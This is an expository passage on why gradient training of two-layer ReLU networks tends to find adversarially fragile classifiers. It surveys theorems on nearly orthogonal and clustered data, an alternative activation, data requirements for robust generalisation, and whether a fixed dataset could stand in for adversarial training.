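Training tends to produce networks that reach a given output margin with small weights. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also give the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example, but this is not always true for a ReLU network.

To show the conflict, Vardi and colleagues use d inputs of length √d, each along its own axis, with half labelled +1 and half −1. Both networks below have one hidden unit per input and output every label exactly. The figures are for d = 10,000, so each input has length 100.

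| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| ℓ2 perturbation that changes the class | At least 50 | 2.8 is enough |

In the robust network, the bias keeps every unit switched off except the one that matches the input. In the fragile network, all the other units are exactly at their threshold. Moving an input slightly towards all 5,000 inputs of the opposite class switches on all of their units at once, and their small outputs add up. The fragile network has smaller weights, so it does better on the minimisation problem.

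The general theorem concerns m training examples of length √d that are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest overlap |xᵢ · xⱼ| between two of them, it requires

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

Each class must also make up at least a fraction c of the examples. A robust network then exists, in which changing the predicted class of any training example takes a perturbation of order √d. But in every network that satisfies the optimality conditions, a single vector z of length at most order √(d/(c²m)) can change the predicted class of every training example, when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones.

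The proof relies on the optimality conditions, which make each hidden unit's input weights a weighted sum of training examples. Vardi and colleagues first show that the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on every training example. They then choose a perturbation z proportional to Σyᵢxᵢ. Subtracting z from a positive example moves it away from all the positive examples and towards all the negative ones. Because the examples barely overlap, this can't increase the input to any unit that counts towards the positive class, and it increases the input to units that count against it. Some of those units may be off at first, so one part of z brings them up to their threshold. The rest lowers the network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

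The vector z depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that training could reach, whatever its width or initial weights. However, the theorem covers only ℓ2 attacks on the training examples themselves, and only small datasets. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, it applies to at most 1,024 examples even if they are exactly orthogonal, and real photographs are far from orthogonal. In experiments on random data with up to d^1.5 examples, one short perturbation still worked on every example at the margin, and at least 92% of the examples were at the margin.

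### Well-separated clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test examples and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, and the examples scatter around them with standard deviation σ. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.

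By most standards, these data are very good. The clusters are far apart, and a network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies nearly every test example correctly. Changing its prediction takes a perturbation larger than √d/8. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is also robust, so the training set contains all the information a robust classifier needs.

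Frei and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow has high clean accuracy on these data but is fragile when there are many clusters. As before, a single vector changes the predicted class of nearly every test example. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. Relative to the length of the inputs, this bound shrinks as 1/√k, so it is a tenth as large with 100 times as many clusters.

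A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, shows why. It responds to movement along all k centres, so an attacker can move an example a little along each and the effects add up. Near any one example, the robust network responds only to movement along that example's own cluster centre. The trained ReLU networks are not linear, but Frei and colleagues prove that they are also sensitive to all k directions.

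The theorem's condition on the clusters is strict:

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}$$

Here μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. With 3,072 dimensions and exactly orthogonal centres, this condition allows at most nine clusters when σ is 1/√d, or about 0.018. When σ is 1, it doesn't allow even two. The result therefore applies mainly to inputs with far more dimensions than CIFAR-10 images, and is little direct evidence about photographs or deep networks. It does prove that standard training can miss a robust solution even when the data are clean and well separated.

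### When the bias favours robustness

A different activation function may reverse the bias. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar data, with K clusters whose centres μₖ have length 1 and are orthogonal. They compared two classifiers:

$$F(x)=\max\Big(0,\sum_{k\in +}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\sum_{k\in -}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)$$

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\in +}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^p-\sum_{k\in -}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^p$$

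The plus and minus signs under the sums refer to the clusters of the positive and negative classes. F uses only the combined direction of each class, while F⁽ᵖ⁾ keeps the clusters separate. Suppose each class has 50 clusters, and an attacker takes an example at a positive centre and moves it 0.015 away from every positive centre and 0.015 towards every negative one, for a total ℓ2 distance of 0.15. F falls from 1 to −0.5. With p = 3, F⁽ᵖ⁾ falls only to 0.96, because cubing makes the 50 small contributions from the negative clusters negligible.

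For tight clusters in high dimensions, Min and Vidal prove that F fails against perturbations of length about 1/√K, or 0.1 here. F⁽ᵖ⁾ with p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of length up to almost √2/2, or 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres. They conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches F with ordinary ReLU units, and F⁽ᵖ⁾ with units that use a power p of at least 3, but not too large. Units with such a power respond much less than ReLU units to inputs that point in a different direction from their weights. At an angle of 60 degrees and p = 3, their output is a quarter of a ReLU unit's.

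The theorem is about the two formulas. Whether training finds them is still a conjecture, supported by partial analysis and experiments. Min and Vidal also report that shallow networks with the new units were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. If the conjecture is right, the same training set can produce a fragile or a robust classifier depending on the activation function, so a training set could be called robust only for specific networks.

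*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies the tendency to merge clusters as a cause of fragility, again on clustered data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of optimiser or architecture can significantly affect robustness even when the training loss includes the attack. Adversarial training therefore doesn't remove implicit bias, although it penalises fragile solutions directly.

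### How much data, and which data

Robustness also takes more examples to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), researchers adversarially trained networks on subsets of the training data of increasing size and chose the best result at each size. The networks needed significantly more training examples to reach a given accuracy on attacked test images than on clean ones.

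This applies to examples drawn at random from a distribution, so it need not hold for small distilled datasets, whose designed examples can each carry much more information. In the linear case used to explain adv-KIP, a single optimised input was enough to produce the robust classifier. The designer still needs many real examples to work out what that input should be, so the burden of learning robustness moves from the person training the network to the person making the dataset.

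Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the expected error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability depends only on whether the prediction changes under perturbation, so a training algorithm can improve it with unlabelled images. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using unlabelled images made adversarially trained networks more robust on test images.

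Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple statistical models, extra examples can widen the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and standard classifiers before eventually narrowing it. A network can also fit noise in its training set without losing clean accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) argues that such a model can still be vulnerable to attack, both for linear models and for two-layer networks in the kernel regime.

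Robustness depends on the kind of images as well as their number. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) transformed image datasets in ways that preserve their meaning, then adversarially trained and tested networks on the transformed versions. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, but robust accuracy could change considerably. This supports the idea that data influence robustness, but it doesn't show that a training dataset alone can make a classifier robust, because the researchers also transformed the test images and still needed adversarial training.

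How much a network can learn from an image also depends on the network's size. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four architectures, using six adversarial methods with ten random seeds each. They counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of an architecture misclassified at their most robust epoch. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

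Their theory, again for a two-layer network, suggests that confident labels on such images make a small network memorise noise and become less robust, and that uncertain labels avoid this. A dataset with fixed labels might therefore suit a large network but harm a small one, though Lee and Chung studied this only in networks trained against attacks.

### Could fixed data replace fresh attacks?

Adversarial training recomputes its perturbations because the worst perturbation depends on the current weights. Suppose each example has one strong number equal to its label and 100 weak numbers equal to 0.1 times the label, and the attacker can shift each number by 0.2. As in the earlier toy case, training sets each weight to the average of the label times the corresponding number. A classifier trained on the clean data has only positive weights, so the attack changes each strong number to 0.8 times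 the label and each weak number to −0.1 times the label.

A new classifier trained on a saved copy of these attacked examples gets a weight of 0.8 on the strong number and −0.1 on each weak one. It then misclassifies even a clean positive example, with an output of 0.8 − 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.2. Fresh attacks during training would correct this, because once the weak weights become negative, the worst perturbation turns each weak number into 0.3 times the label, which pushes the weights back towards zero.

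A fixed dataset can produce the same result as this back-and-forth. If it contains three examples of the first attack for every one of the second, the weak numbers average (3 × −0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0 times the label. Standard training then puts all the weight on the strong number and produces a robust classifier. More generally, when the loss is convex in the weights, as for linear classifiers, the minimax theorem implies under mild conditions that the robust classifier minimises the loss on some fixed mix of attacked examples, though other classifiers may too.

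A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so training is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss. Even if a robust network had the lowest possible loss on some fixed mix of training examples, fragile networks might match it, and which one training reached would depend on the training algorithm's implicit bias. The dataset also cannot include every possible attack, since the ℓ∞ region around one CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

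Saved attacks made networks partly robust in fine-tuning experiments by Wu, Li and colleagues, but those networks had already trained on ordinary photographs. A network that starts from random weights has different weaknesses at each stage of training, and a fixed dataset would have to address all of them.

None of these results proves that a dataset can't lead standard training to a robust solution. The theorems about fragile networks cover two-layer networks and particular arrangements of data, and a designer could choose another arrangement. For example, adding correctly labelled attacked copies of the clusters would stop the original fragile network from fitting the training set, and the theorems don't establish how robust the next solution would be. The experiment by Loo, Hasani and colleagues suggests a more specific goal of finding images that make standard training develop the same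 features as adversarial training. Adv-KIP could not be used for this because its kernel never changes. Methods that optimise images through real networks could be used in principle, but the full-size method of Wu, Li and colleagues optimises only one training step ahead.
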